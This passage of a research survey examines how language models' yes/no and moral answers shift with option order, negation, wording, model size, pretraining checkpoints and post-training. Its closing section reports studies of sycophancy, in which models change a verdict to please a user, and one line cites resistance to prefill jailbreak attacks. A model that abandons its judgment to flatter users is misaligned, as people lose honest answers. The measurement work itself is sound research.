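The test can't show that, because the team had already randomized whether the better response was A or B. A model that chose "A" every time would score about 50% in both rounds and so pass the test.

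A less extreme model could also pass. If 50 items have the better response at A and another 50 have it at B, a model with a bias towards "A" might get 45 of the first group right and 20 of the second, a total of 65. After the swap, the better response is at B in the first group and at A in the second, so the model would get 20 of the first group right and 45 of the second. The total is still 65, although the model now chooses a different response on at least 50 of the 100 items.

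High accuracy limits how many items can flip. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 83.9% and then 83.3%, so it was wrong on about 16% of items in one round and 17% in the other. Even if it never got the same item wrong twice, it preferred the same response in both orders on at least about two thirds of all items. For a model that scored 64% in both rounds, the same calculation guarantees only 28%.

With thousands of items placed at random, the two halves would be nearly equal in size, so a consistent bias towards one letter would cancel out. This makes the small changes uninformative and the large drop for Qwen3 14B puzzling. The drop may have occurred because some replies named neither option. That would also explain why Qwen2.5 7B scored about 41% in both rounds, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

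Moral questions have no agreed correct answers, so a researcher can't compare accuracy between the two orders and has to compare the model's answers question by question. The most direct result to report is the share of questions on which the model favors the same moral position in both orders.

### Splitting a yes/no bias into word and place

Averaging over option orders removes the effect of an option's position in the list, but not the effect of the answer word itself. Huang measured that effect separately in the moral dilemma study introduced earlier. The study has 20 dilemmas, on subjects such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistributing wealth and assisted dying. Cheung and colleagues had used most of them to show that models often answer "no" both when asked to support an action and when asked to reject it. Huang ran them on ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and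 Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, totalling 1.35 million trials. The main results use 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer two about veterinary decisions.

In the yes/no part of the study, the prompts come in pairs that differ only in the verb. One asks whether the model approves of an action, and the other asks whether it opposes the action. Each pair appears both with "yes" listed first and with "no" listed first.

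A coherent respondent should answer "yes" to exactly half of the questions in such a set, since approving of an action means not opposing it. The contrast b measures departure from that half. It equals 2 × (share of "yes") − 1, so it ranges from −1 (always "no") to +1 (always "yes").

Let w be the pull of the word "yes" and p the pull of first place. When "yes" comes first, the two pulls act on the same answer. When "no" comes first, the pull of first place acts against "yes". So

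b(yes first) = w + p

b(no first) = w − p

As in the earlier example, half the sum of the two contrasts gives w, and half the difference gives p.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned off had the largest contrast in the study. With "yes" first, it splits as follows:

−0.91 = −0.70 − 0.21

The word term of −0.70 means the model favoured "no", and the position term of −0.21 means it favoured the option printed last. Since "no" comes last in this order, the two biases add together, and the model answered "yes" only about 4.5% of the time. With "no" first, they partly cancel (−0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49), and the model answered "yes" about 25% of the time. Reversing the options therefore helped, but the model still answered "no" to about three quarters of the questions when it should have answered "no" to half.

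The exact figures for Sonnet 4.5 are uncertain because Huang could use only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of matched answers. Many replies didn't open with a clear "yes" or "no". The missing replies alone are unlikely to explain such a large effect, but they could have changed its size.

The direction of the position term also varied. The Claude models with a sizeable term favoured the last option, while the two Gemini models favoured the first. The same model could also favour the opposite position when the answer labels changed. An order correction that works for "yes" and "no" may therefore be wrong for "A" and "B".

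### Verdict attachment

The word term still combines two possible preferences. A model could favour the token "yes", perhaps because it is common in similar text, or it could favour affirming whatever the question proposes.

Swapping "yes" and "no" on the page can't separate these, because "yes" still affirms the proposal wherever it appears. Nor can swapping "approve" and "oppose", which changes the proposal but not the link between "yes" and affirming it. To break that link, Huang told models to reply with one letter for yes and another for no. The design varies three features:

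- the verb, "approve" or "oppose"
- which letter stands for yes
- which answer comes first.

This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 prompts. Each letter stands for yes in four of them, yes comes first in four, and yes supports the action in four. A model that always chose the same stance on the action, the same letter or the same position would therefore affirm in exactly four. Huang calls any remaining preference for affirming or rejecting "verdict attachment", and measures it on the same scale from −1 to 1.

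The table compares it with the ordinary yes/no contrast for five models with reasoning turned off.

| Model | Yes/no contrast with "yes" first | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.26 |

The models rank in almost the opposite order on the two tests. The older Claude models strongly favoured the word "no" but had no detectable preference for rejecting proposals. Luna looked nearly unbiased in the yes/no test but affirmed in about 71% of the lettered trials. The preference for affirming also appeared when Huang replaced the letters with numerals or with plus and minus signs.

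Luna's word term in the yes/no test was only −0.03. If the same preference for affirming was present there, a pull of about −0.45 against the token "yes" must have offset it. The preference may instead depend on how the prompt is built. Huang's follow-up partly supports this. It replaced the one-verb swap with two fully rewritten questions, each asking about one of the two courses of action. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, and its word term went from −0.03 to −0.29. The +0.42 is therefore a result for one way of asking the question rather than a fixed trait of Luna.

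Averaging over the crossed prompts still recovered a usable stance. The averaged stance from the yes/no and letter prompts had a median correlation of 0.87 with the decisions the models stated in their own words, as classified by a second model. This is encouraging for base models, which can't reliably write out a decision but can be given all the crossed prompts.

All ten models were post-trained, so none of these results comes from a base model. The method can also be used on base models, where it takes less compute because there is no need to sample replies. The main obstacle is that a small base model may fail to apply the instruction that "A" stands for yes. Asking easy factual questions in the same eight versions would expose this problem, because a model that can't use the letters will get those wrong too.

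### Do models prefer "yes" or "no"?

People tend to agree with statements in surveys whatever the content, a habit called acquiescence. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on human writing do the same. Their nine models included the base versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For 176 US opinion questions, they turned a choice between two answers into a question like "Wouldn't you agree that…?" They also reversed the order of the options in another 271 questions. They sampled 50 answers to each version.

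No model reproduced the human pattern across all the biases tested. The base models were more likely than their chat versions to shift their answers when the wording changed, as in the acquiescence questions. But typing errors, which don't affect people's answers, usually shifted the chat version more when both versions of a model shifted significantly.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), the study of legal texts mentioned earlier, tested five post-trained models and found that they leaned towards "no" in English. A neutral prompt asked, for example, whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Other prompts asked whether it was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. In English, replacing the neutral prompt with the plain yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "Void" by 31–203%. Four of the five models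 also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than they chose "Void" in the neutral one, even though "no" to that version implies "Valid". Braun concludes that the models favour the word "no" regardless of what it means. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

The published counts don't support that conclusion very well. The "agree" and "disagree" questions form a flip pair, so a coherent model would answer "yes" to half of them overall. In English, four of the models answered "yes" to 60–65% and GPT-4o to 49%. By this measure, the bias was mostly towards "yes".

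The neutral prompt may have caused the difference. It always listed the option equivalent to "yes" first, so a preference for the first option would have inflated that answer's share and made every yes/no version seem to lean toward "no" by comparison. The "yes" answers may also reflect order, because the prompts always printed "Yes" before "No". Without reversed orders, neither result can be attributed to the words "yes" and "no" themselves.

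Other results confirm that the bias has no universal direction. The models in Moore and colleagues' study tended towards "yes", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended towards "no", so the bias has to be measured for each model and format.

Some researchers estimate a model's bias toward one answer once and subtract it. Huang cites two versions. Zhao and colleagues (2021) measure the model's preference among the answers when the prompt has no real content, and Bhatt and Ivanova (2025) correct a general preference for "yes" over "no" at the token level. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 when "N/A" replaces the question and 0.80 when the real question is there. Subtracting the first log-odds (0.85) from the second (1.39) leaves 0.54, which corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.63.

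This takes only one extra prompt, but it assumes the pull is the same with and without a real question. A flip pair measures the pull on the question itself, which requires a second version of every question. When the two estimates disagree, the one from the flip pair is safer to trust, provided the model can handle the negation or the opposite verb.

### What "yes" means after a negative question

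In English, both "yes" and "no" are ambiguous answers to a negative question, such as "Do you not agree?" or the earlier "Was it not wrong?" In Japanese, "hai" (yes) in reply to a neutral negative question confirms the negative, so answering "hai" to "Do you not agree?" means the speaker doesn't agree. German has the word "doch" for contradicting a negative, and French has "si".

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight assistants to questions about up to 105 short moral stories, in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. Some prompts asked a plain question, such as whether what a character did was wrong, and others used the negative form, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The models had to start their reply with "yes" or "no" and complete the sentence.

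The researchers then classified each reply in two ways. First, they applied a fixed rule to the opening word, counting "yes" as a judgment that the act was wrong. Second, they had another model read the whole sentence and identify the position it asserted. The two methods disagreed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions.

The sentences were a more reliable guide to the models' judgments than the opening words. Across the stories, the sentences had a median correlation of 0.94 with the judgments that the models gave when they didn't have to start with "yes" or "no". The opening words had a correlation of only 0.67 with the sentences from the same replies. Having to start with "yes" or "no" had therefore hardly changed the models' judgments, but the fixed rule had assigned the wrong meaning to many of the opening words.

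The bias was milder on plain questions. Every combination of model and language leaned towards "no", with an average score of −0.22 on the flip-pair scale. This means answering "yes" to about 39% of questions, when a coherent model would answer "yes" to 50%. The size of the lean depended mostly on the particular combination of model and language, so a correction estimated in English may not work for the same model in German.

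A researcher who reads only a base model's next-token probability has no sentence to check the "yes" against. Huang and colleagues found one format that avoids the ambiguity, in which each letter stands for a full statement, such as "A. What Finn did was wrong" and "B. What Finn did was right". These letters did not conflict with the rest of the reply more often after negative questions. The assistants still slightly favoured the second option and the statement that repeated the question's term, so a researcher would need to vary both the order of the statements and whether the question says "wrong" or "right".

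## Do larger models and longer pretraining give more consistent answers?

Larger base models change their answers somewhat less often when someone rewords a question or reorders its options. They are not consistently better at handling negation. In some model families, the larger models did worse on negated questions, and recent base models of about the same size differ enormously in how well they answer them.

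Size means the number of parameters, and the amount of pretraining means the number of tokens a model is trained on. Developers usually increase both at once and change the training text too, so comparing an old small model with a new large one can't show which change affected consistency.

Larger or longer-trained models also learn more facts, which can raise or lower their scores on a consistency test even if they handle wording no differently.

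### Two studies of negation from 2023

Truong, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Language models are not naysayers*, tested two families of base models, GPT-Neo (125 million to 6 billion parameters) and OPT (up to 6.7 billion). Their main test had 3,360 unfinished negated facts, such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of", each paired with a list of words that would make the sentence false. The score, the weighted hit rate, adds up the probabilities of the model's top few words and gives the share that falls on listed words, so lower is better. If the top three words were "drug" at 0.20, "food" at 0.12 and "toy" at 0.08, and only "drug" was on the list, the hit rate would be 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50.

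All the GPT-Neo models had hit rates below 0.15 (lower is better), but the rate rose with model size, so the smallest model did best. OPT followed a similar trend. Truong and colleagues conclude that larger models are less sensitive to negation.

A simpler explanation is that the smallest model may have scored best because it had learned the least. A model that hasn't learned what ibuprofen is will rarely write "painkiller", with or without "isn't". Two other kinds of test in the study support this explanation. When the models had to classify two words as synonyms or antonyms, they scored about 50% at every size, which is the level of guessing. On logical inferences that involved negation, size had almost no effect. If larger models were less sensitive to negation, these scores should also have fallen as size increased, although they had little room to fall.

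The evidence about true base models stops at about 7 billion parameters. GPT-3, which has 175 billion, seemed to continue the trend, scoring 0.172 compared with 0.083 for the largest GPT-Neo model. But Truong and colleagues used text-davinci-001 as their base version of GPT-3, and it had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, according to *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023).

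Zhang and colleagues did test the original GPT-3 models. Their dataset, NeQA, has 1,718 negated questions, each with two lettered options. One example is "Lizards do not have a?", with the options "tail" and "song". The main experiments used 100 of these questions. The table shows the accuracy of the four GPT-3 base models on the negated questions with three prompts, and on the same questions without the negation.

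| Prompt | 350 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question alone | 54% | 54% | 36% | 33% |
| With a hint | 55% | 47% | 35% | 51% |
| With examples solved step by step | 48% | 48% | 53% | 65% |
| Plain question, no negation | 44% | 47% | 61% | 76% |

Depending on the prompt, accuracy on negated questions thus fell with model size, rose, or fell and then rose. The trend also depended on the model family. When the prompt contained only the question, accuracy fell with size in the GPT-3, Cohere and Jurassic families, while in OpenAI's fine-tuned GPT-3 series it dropped to 31% and then recovered to 71% in the newest model.

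Some of these trends are weak. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, so GPT-3's drop from 54% to 33% is unlikely to be chance, but Cohere's drop from 44% to 38% could be. The rising scores also depended heavily on the two stronger prompts. The hint told the model to choose the wrong answer to the original question if it saw a negation, and the solved examples spelled out the same procedure. A rising score shows that a large model can follow this procedure, but not that it would respond correctly to "not" without being told how. When the examples gave only the answers, without the reasoning, the largest GPT-3 model scored 22%.

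### Why knowing more can lower the score

A score of 22% on a two-option test can't come from guessing. The model must often have chosen the answer to the plain question. Zhang and colleagues explain the three trends by splitting the task into two skills. Let a be the model's accuracy on the plain question, and u the chance that it registers the negation and switches its answer. Then

accuracy on the negated question = ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

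The first term covers questions where the model would answer the plain version correctly and switches its answer when the question is negated. The second covers questions where it would answer the plain version incorrectly and fails to switch, so its two mistakes produce the right answer.

Consider three hypothetical models in order of size:

- The small model has a = 0.6 and u = 0. It never registers the negation, so it scores 0.4.
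- The medium model has a = 0.8 and u = 0. It knows more but still ignores the negation, so it scores 0.2.
- The large model has a = 0.9 and u = 0.9. It scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

The negated scores fall and then rise, although neither skill ever gets worse. Under the formula, each extra point of plain accuracy changes the negated score by 2u − 1 points, so added knowledge lowers the score when u is below 0.5 and raises it when u is above 0.5.

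The formula also shows why accuracy on negated questions is a poor measure of consistency. Under the formula's assumptions, a model gives coherent answers to a question and its negation with probability u, regardless of a. The small and medium models are therefore equally inconsistent, even though one scores twice as high as the other on negated questions.

The appendix of *Beyond Positive Scaling* gives the same formula in different notation and estimates u from a separate test, in which the model classifies a sentence and its negation as "the same" or "different". If t is the accuracy on this test, then u = (t − 0.5) / 0.5, so chance accuracy gives u = 0. The largest GPT-3 model scored 53%, which gives u = 0.06. Given 76% accuracy on the questions without negation, the formula predicts 27% on the negated questions, fairly close to the actual 33%.

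The estimate fails for the 6.7-billion model, which scored only 22% on the separate test. That gives u = −0.56, and a probability can't be negative. The correct answer in this test was apparently always "different", so the score also depends on which word the model prefers. The largest model's score rose to 83% with the stronger version of the prompt, but that version begins with the statement that negated sentences are different from original ones, which may have given the model the answer.

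Solving the main formula for u, using the accuracies in the table, is safer. This gives about −0.14 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which is within the margin of error of zero, and 0.17 for the 175-billion-parameter model. So although accuracy on negated questions fell from 36% to 33%, the tendency to register the negation probably didn't decline and may have grown slightly.

The dataset as a whole supports the two-skill explanation. To make the trends easier to see, Zhang and colleagues drew their 100 questions from a subset on which plain accuracy clearly rose with size. In two of the groups they left out, GPT-3's plain accuracy did not rise strongly with size and its accuracy on the negated versions did not fall strongly, which is what the formula predicts when u is near zero. Because the 100 questions came from that subset, the fall in the table is also steeper than it would be for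 a random set of negated questions.

### What recent models do with negation

Both studies cover models from 2022 or earlier, and Truong and colleagues warned that their findings might not hold for newer ones. For short factual statements, they don't always hold. Some recent base models, such as Qwen3 8B, ordered Laubrock's negated statements almost perfectly, though others of similar size did badly.

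Comparisons within one model family show the effect of size more clearly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" They measured how often a model changed its answer to the negated question, counting only pairs where it got the plain question right. This removes the effect of knowledge, so the rate is close to a direct measurement of u. For Gemma 3, the rate was 39% at 4 billion parameters, 47% at 12 billion and 63% at 27 billion.

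These models were assistants, and few people would ever ask what is *not* the capital of Spain, so the low rates don't mean the models would misjudge an ordinary negated sentence. The rate also didn't rise steadily on all six sets of questions. On one, it dropped from 66% to 50% before rising to 70%. Newer commercial models aren't always better, since GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 48% of cases.

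In the same study, the models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to the way the models produce an alternative, by suppressing the original answer and promoting a favourite from the same category, such as "Paris". The suppression may be too weak when the original answer has strong support. This helps explain why size alone doesn't solve the problem, since a larger model can get better at registering negation while its answers also become harder to suppress.

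The value of u is low both when a model fails to register a negation and when it registers the negation internally but still answers incorrectly, because u depends only on the answer. *How Language Models Process Negation* found parts of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that handle negation correctly, and traced many of the wrong answers to shortcuts in late layers. Disabling the components responsible for these shortcuts greatly improved accuracy.

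### Negation over the course of pretraining

The number of training tokens has a less regular effect than the number of parameters. In *Emergent Inabilities?*, Michaelov and Bergen (2023) varied the two separately, testing Pythia base models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens. Neither size nor training had a clear overall effect on NeQA, though there was some sign that longer training helped the larger models more than the smaller ones.

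Michaelov and Bergen also report another team's results for Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens. In the two largest, accuracy on NeQA began to fall during training. This could still be consistent with the Pythia results. If u is still small, a model that is learning facts quickly should get worse at negated questions, and larger models learn facts faster.

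More training on negation might raise u. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small scale by training GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews with an added sentence, such as "This does suggest it is good". A small fraction of the added sentences contained "not".

When 0.01% of the training sentences contained negation, larger models were worse at completing negated sentences. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose with model size, and at 1%, it rose throughout. Training on the text three times instead of once had an effect similar to including more negation. With three passes, accuracy at 0.01% fell and then rose with size, and at 0.1% it rose steadily. The sentences are artificial and the models small, but the researchers changed only the exposure to negation, so the experiment is better causal evidence than a comparison of finished models. It also suggests how two models of the same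 size could end up with opposite scores.

### Paraphrases

Larger models are only slightly more consistent across paraphrases. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) tested the first LLaMA base models on a corrected version of ParaRel, the collection of reworded facts. The corrected version excludes facts with ambiguous subjects, such as the Audi R8, a name shared by two different cars, and facts with two conflicting answers. It contains 21,830 facts of 30 kinds.

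| Model | Pairs of wordings with the same answer | Accuracy with the original wording | Right with every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% |
| LLaMA 13B | 68% | 70% | 39% |
| LLaMA 30B | 70% | 75% | 42% |
| LLaMA 65B | 71% | 75% | 43% |

A model nine times as large was four percentage points more consistent, a gain of a little over one point per doubling in size. At that rate, reaching 90% would take more than a dozen further doublings. Some of the gain probably comes from greater knowledge, since accuracy rose by twice as much as consistency.

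Giving a model a text that states the fact helped much more than making the model larger. Atlas, a model with 330 million parameters that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, reached 74% with the passages and 60% without them. This helps with factual questions but not with moral ones, which have no passage to look up.

The effect of the number of pretraining tokens is clearest in Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* Each problem in their test gives a situation, a conclusion and a new piece of information, and the model judges whether the new information makes the conclusion more or less likely. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball, the conclusion is that she is getting a strike, and the new information is that the ball falls in the gutter first. Crowdworkers reworded the new information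 in several ways, and one of the researchers checked every paraphrase.

Srikanth and colleagues measure the chance that two wordings of the same problem are both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly. The lowest possible value depends on the model's accuracy. A model that gets 80% of the wordings right for every problem gives matching results 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and no model with 80% accuracy can score lower. At 90% accuracy, the minimum is 82%. Consistency can therefore rise simply because accuracy rises, so they also estimate how much of the variation between right and wrong answers comes from wording and how much from some problems being harder than others.

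The models were versions of RoBERTa, a fill-in-the-blank model like BERT, pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion tokens. All had 125 million parameters except the first, which had 45 million. Consistency and accuracy both rose with each increase in pretraining data. Up to 100 million tokens, consistency rose more than the gains in accuracy alone would explain. After that, the share of variation due to wording hardly changed, so the gains in accuracy roughly explain the later gains in consistency.

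However, Srikanth and colleagues fine-tuned all of these models on the same reasoning problems before the test, because a RoBERTa model can't do the task otherwise. The results show that more pretraining helps a model learn the task during fine-tuning, but not whether it would make the model's answers more consistent without fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning also affected consistency. In a separate experiment with a larger RoBERTa, models that had seen at most 5% of the training problems were highly consistent because they gave the same answer to every problem. Their consistency fell as they learned to tell the problems apart.

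The token counts are also tiny by current standards. The OLMo 3 base models were trained on trillions of tokens, so the fast early phase ended long before the point at which people would normally use them.

### Option order

The best evidence on how model size affects order effects comes from assistants. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions. They put every correct answer at A, then at B, then C, then D, and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The table gives this difference in percentage points for four Qwen3 models.

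| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five examples | Step-by-step answer | Average over all four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 6.6 |

Going by the averages, larger models seem to be less affected by order, up to a point. GPT-5.2, at 4.4 points, and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4, at 4.6, did no better than the 32-billion-parameter model. But half of the prompts behind these averages let the model reason first, which lowers the order effect. Such reasoning isn't possible when a researcher reads the next-token probability. In the first column, which is closest to the usual procedure for base models, the 235-billion-parameter model was almost as sensitive to position as the smallest one.

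Base models seem to follow roughly the same pattern, since Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the strongest A-bias in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Above that size, the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how much the order of the options affects the answer.

Knowledge again explains part of the difference in consistency. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measured how often a model's answer changed when the options were reordered, and found that this happened less often as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). The changes were concentrated on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. A larger model may therefore look more consistent on an exam simply because it is more often sure of the answer.

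That would also explain a result that *Bits or permutations?* (2026) attributes to Tamba, who tested four commercial models with each question's options in every possible order. The effect of position was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, there were too few errors for the effect to show. The flip-pair measurements have the same saturation problem, since a strong pull can go undetected when a model is far from its tipping point.

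On contested moral questions, a base model may assign "yes" and "no" about equal probability. A small preference for the first option can then decide the answer, whatever the model's size. The improvements on exams are therefore weak evidence that larger models' moral answers depend less on the order of the options.

### Checkpoints that switch back and forth

So far, more training has meant gradual change, but a 2026 study found sudden reversals. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, followed the OLMo 3 and Apertus base models through their main pretraining runs. They built tests in which a shallow pattern and the actual task lead to different answers. In one, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers happen to count upwards:

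- 8 − 7 = 1
- 1 + 1 = 2
- 192 − 189 = 3
- 68 − 60 = ?

A model answers 4 if it continues the count and 8 if it does the subtraction. The actual prompts had 32 solved sums. OLMo 3 32B got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call these swings mode-hopping.

In the test closest to yes/no judgments, the model labels claims as true or false. The prompt contains correctly labeled examples that are obviously true or obviously false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". The model then labels surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and common misconceptions. Accuracy on these claims rose and fell throughout pretraining, so later checkpoints weren't reliably better at distinguishing true claims from ones that only sound true.

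The model may have known the fact about Mercury throughout these reversals. In the examples, every true claim also sounds true and every false claim sounds false, so they fit both "label what is true" and "label what sounds true". A checkpoint could know the fact and still follow the second instruction. Either way, a researcher who reads only the answer sees the probability of "True" reverse on an unchanged question.

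Wen and colleagues tested several ordinary explanations:

- General noise would affect other tests too, but accuracy on ten common datasets stayed stable.
- A small change in probability can flip an answer and so exaggerate a change in accuracy, but the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers jumped as well.
- If each training step threw the model about, one more step should change its answers. It had almost no effect, even with a very large step size.
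- Averaging the weights of five checkpoints from different parts of the swing reduced the problem without removing it.

Their explanation is that general and shallow ways of answering compete for limited parameters, and the text in each stretch of training determines which one the model uses. As evidence, they continued training one OLMo 3 32B checkpoint on text selected to favour either counting or calculating. Both selections made the model more consistent in the intended direction, while random text left it switching back and forth. They describe this experiment as preliminary, and it covers only the counting test.

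The pattern changed with model size but did not disappear. OLMo 3 7B often gave the shallow answer throughout training, and its score on one letter-counting test stayed near 0%. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the general answer more often but could suddenly stop giving it. The smaller model would score as more consistent on a measure that only compares neighbouring checkpoints, because it kept giving the same wrong answers.

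Michaelov and Bergen found the same conflict between true and plausible answers in earlier work on the Pythia models, but with a steady trend. They used TruthfulQA, where the model chooses between a true answer and a popular misconception, such as resting and taking antibiotics for a viral infection. Larger models did worse. Performance also fell with longer training, and it fell faster in the larger models. A model that gets better at predicting text also gets better at predicting what people often write, including their mistakes.

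The hopping also matters for prompts with solved examples. If the example answers are all "yes", or alternate between "yes" and "no", they form the kind of pattern that some checkpoints copy. A researcher who compares checkpoints with such a prompt may be measuring how much each one copies, so the order of the example answers should be random and change from prompt to prompt.

### What can one final checkpoint represent?

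Most results on base models come from a single checkpoint per model, usually the last. That is the right checkpoint to test for a developer who is about to turn it into an assistant. But a slightly earlier checkpoint from the same run might have answered differently, so it is risky to attribute a single checkpoint's answers to the training text, the architecture or the model's size.

Differences between checkpoints can persist through further training. Wen and colleagues gave the same further training to two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions and the later one 29.8%. After general training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of attacks that supply the start of a harmful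 reply for the model to continue, compared with 21% for the later one. The earlier checkpoint even did better than the final checkpoint of the pretraining run.

Retraining a model from scratch can also change its answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten times each, changing only the random starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches. Accuracy was nearly the same across runs, apart from two unusual ones, but individual answers often differed. At the end of training, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.5 between runs. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, that means two runs chose the same option about 62% of the time.

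Agreement with a run's own final checkpoint rose until the end of training. Agreement between runs peaked at about 0.7 very early, when models rely mostly on how common each word is, then fell to 0.5 and stayed there. So two runs of a small model may settle on different answers. These models are far smaller than those that researchers usually question about values, and it is unknown whether larger ones agree more across runs.

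The instability also depends on the kind of question. In one test, Wen and colleagues gave OLMo 3 32B a prompt listing about 90 facts about Adolf Hitler without his name. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, the model supplied the name about 90% of the time. On questions that required a further step, such as naming the person's doctor, accuracy swung between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. A plain statement like "The city of Bokaro is in India" should therefore be fairly safe to test on one checkpoint. A moral question for which the training text supports several answers is riskier, but this is an inference, because none of their tests covers moral questions or compares a question with its negation.

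The remedy is to run the same flip pairs on several late checkpoints. Suppose the final checkpoint endorses the position that the cookie narrator acted wrongly with probability 0.70, averaged over negation and option order. If the five checkpoints before it give between 0.67 and 0.73, the leaning is stable over at least that stretch of training. If they range from 0.35 to 0.80, the 0.70 describes only the final checkpoint, however consistent its answers are across wordings. Reporting the range is better than averaging the checkpoints' weights, which would produce a new model that nobody uses. Some of the necessary measurements already exist for moral verdicts, which Huang and Cai measured at 504 pretraining checkpoints from 30 model lineages.

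## Does post-training make the judgments steadier?

Post-training makes some of a model's answers steadier and others less steady. It corrected the answers to negated statements in several of the models Laubrock tested, but most of the tuned models in Moore and colleagues' study were less consistent about values than their base versions. So a finding about an assistant may not hold for its base model. This matters most for moral questions, where much of the evidence on yes/no bias comes from assistants.

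### The lean towards "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared four assistants (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1) with 285 people in the United States on 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good. In follow-up experiments with reworded dilemmas, the assistants often answered "no" both when asked about doing something and when asked about not doing it.

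One of these experiments used everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports an average yes–no gap of 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four assistants. The assistants also tended to choose inaction. On questions about helping others, they chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

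The last experiment looked for the source of these biases. As Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, describes it, the team compared three versions of Llama 3.1:

- the pretrained model, without fine-tuning
- the version fine-tuned for general chatbot use
- Centaur, a version fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments, about 10 million responses from 160 studies.

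Only the chatbot version strongly favoured "no" and inaction. Centaur had also gone through further training, so further training alone can't be the cause. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning for chatbot use.

The pretrained model's lack of bias is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model split evenly between "yes" and "no" would show none either. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the size on which Centaur was built, spread its probability almost evenly across the answers to Haller and colleagues' political questions. If it did the same with moral dilemmas, it would have shown no bias regardless of what it had learned in training.

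Chatbot training could then have exposed a pull that was already there. In the earlier example of Huang's logistic curve, the more susceptible model (m = 0.20, s = 0.20) had a b of 0.46 on a question where it had no leaning. With the same susceptibility but a much broader transition (s = 1), b would be 0.10. Training that made a model more decisive could therefore more than quadruple the measured bias without any change in susceptibility. Comparing the stance z of the pretrained and chatbot versions would help show whether training created the pull or made an existing one more visible.

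### Replies that the model did not write

Huang and Cai followed models through training instead of comparing only the two ends. Their 741 checkpoints come from 30 lineages, each a path from pretraining to a released model, and 504 of the checkpoints are from pretraining. The subject is sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit a user who offers no new evidence. The main test has 240 short moral accounts, including the one about the peanut cookies, and each trial has four steps:

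1. The user presents the account and asks whether the action was wrong or acceptable.
2. The researchers write the assistant's reply themselves. They run every account with "wrong" as this planted verdict and again with "acceptable".
3. The user adds a line. It may state an opinion ("I'm fairly confident this was acceptable"), challenge the reply without naming another answer ("Are you sure?"), or mention only that the user has been looking at the question again this evening.
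4. The user asks for a final verdict, and the researchers rescale the probabilities of the two verdict words.

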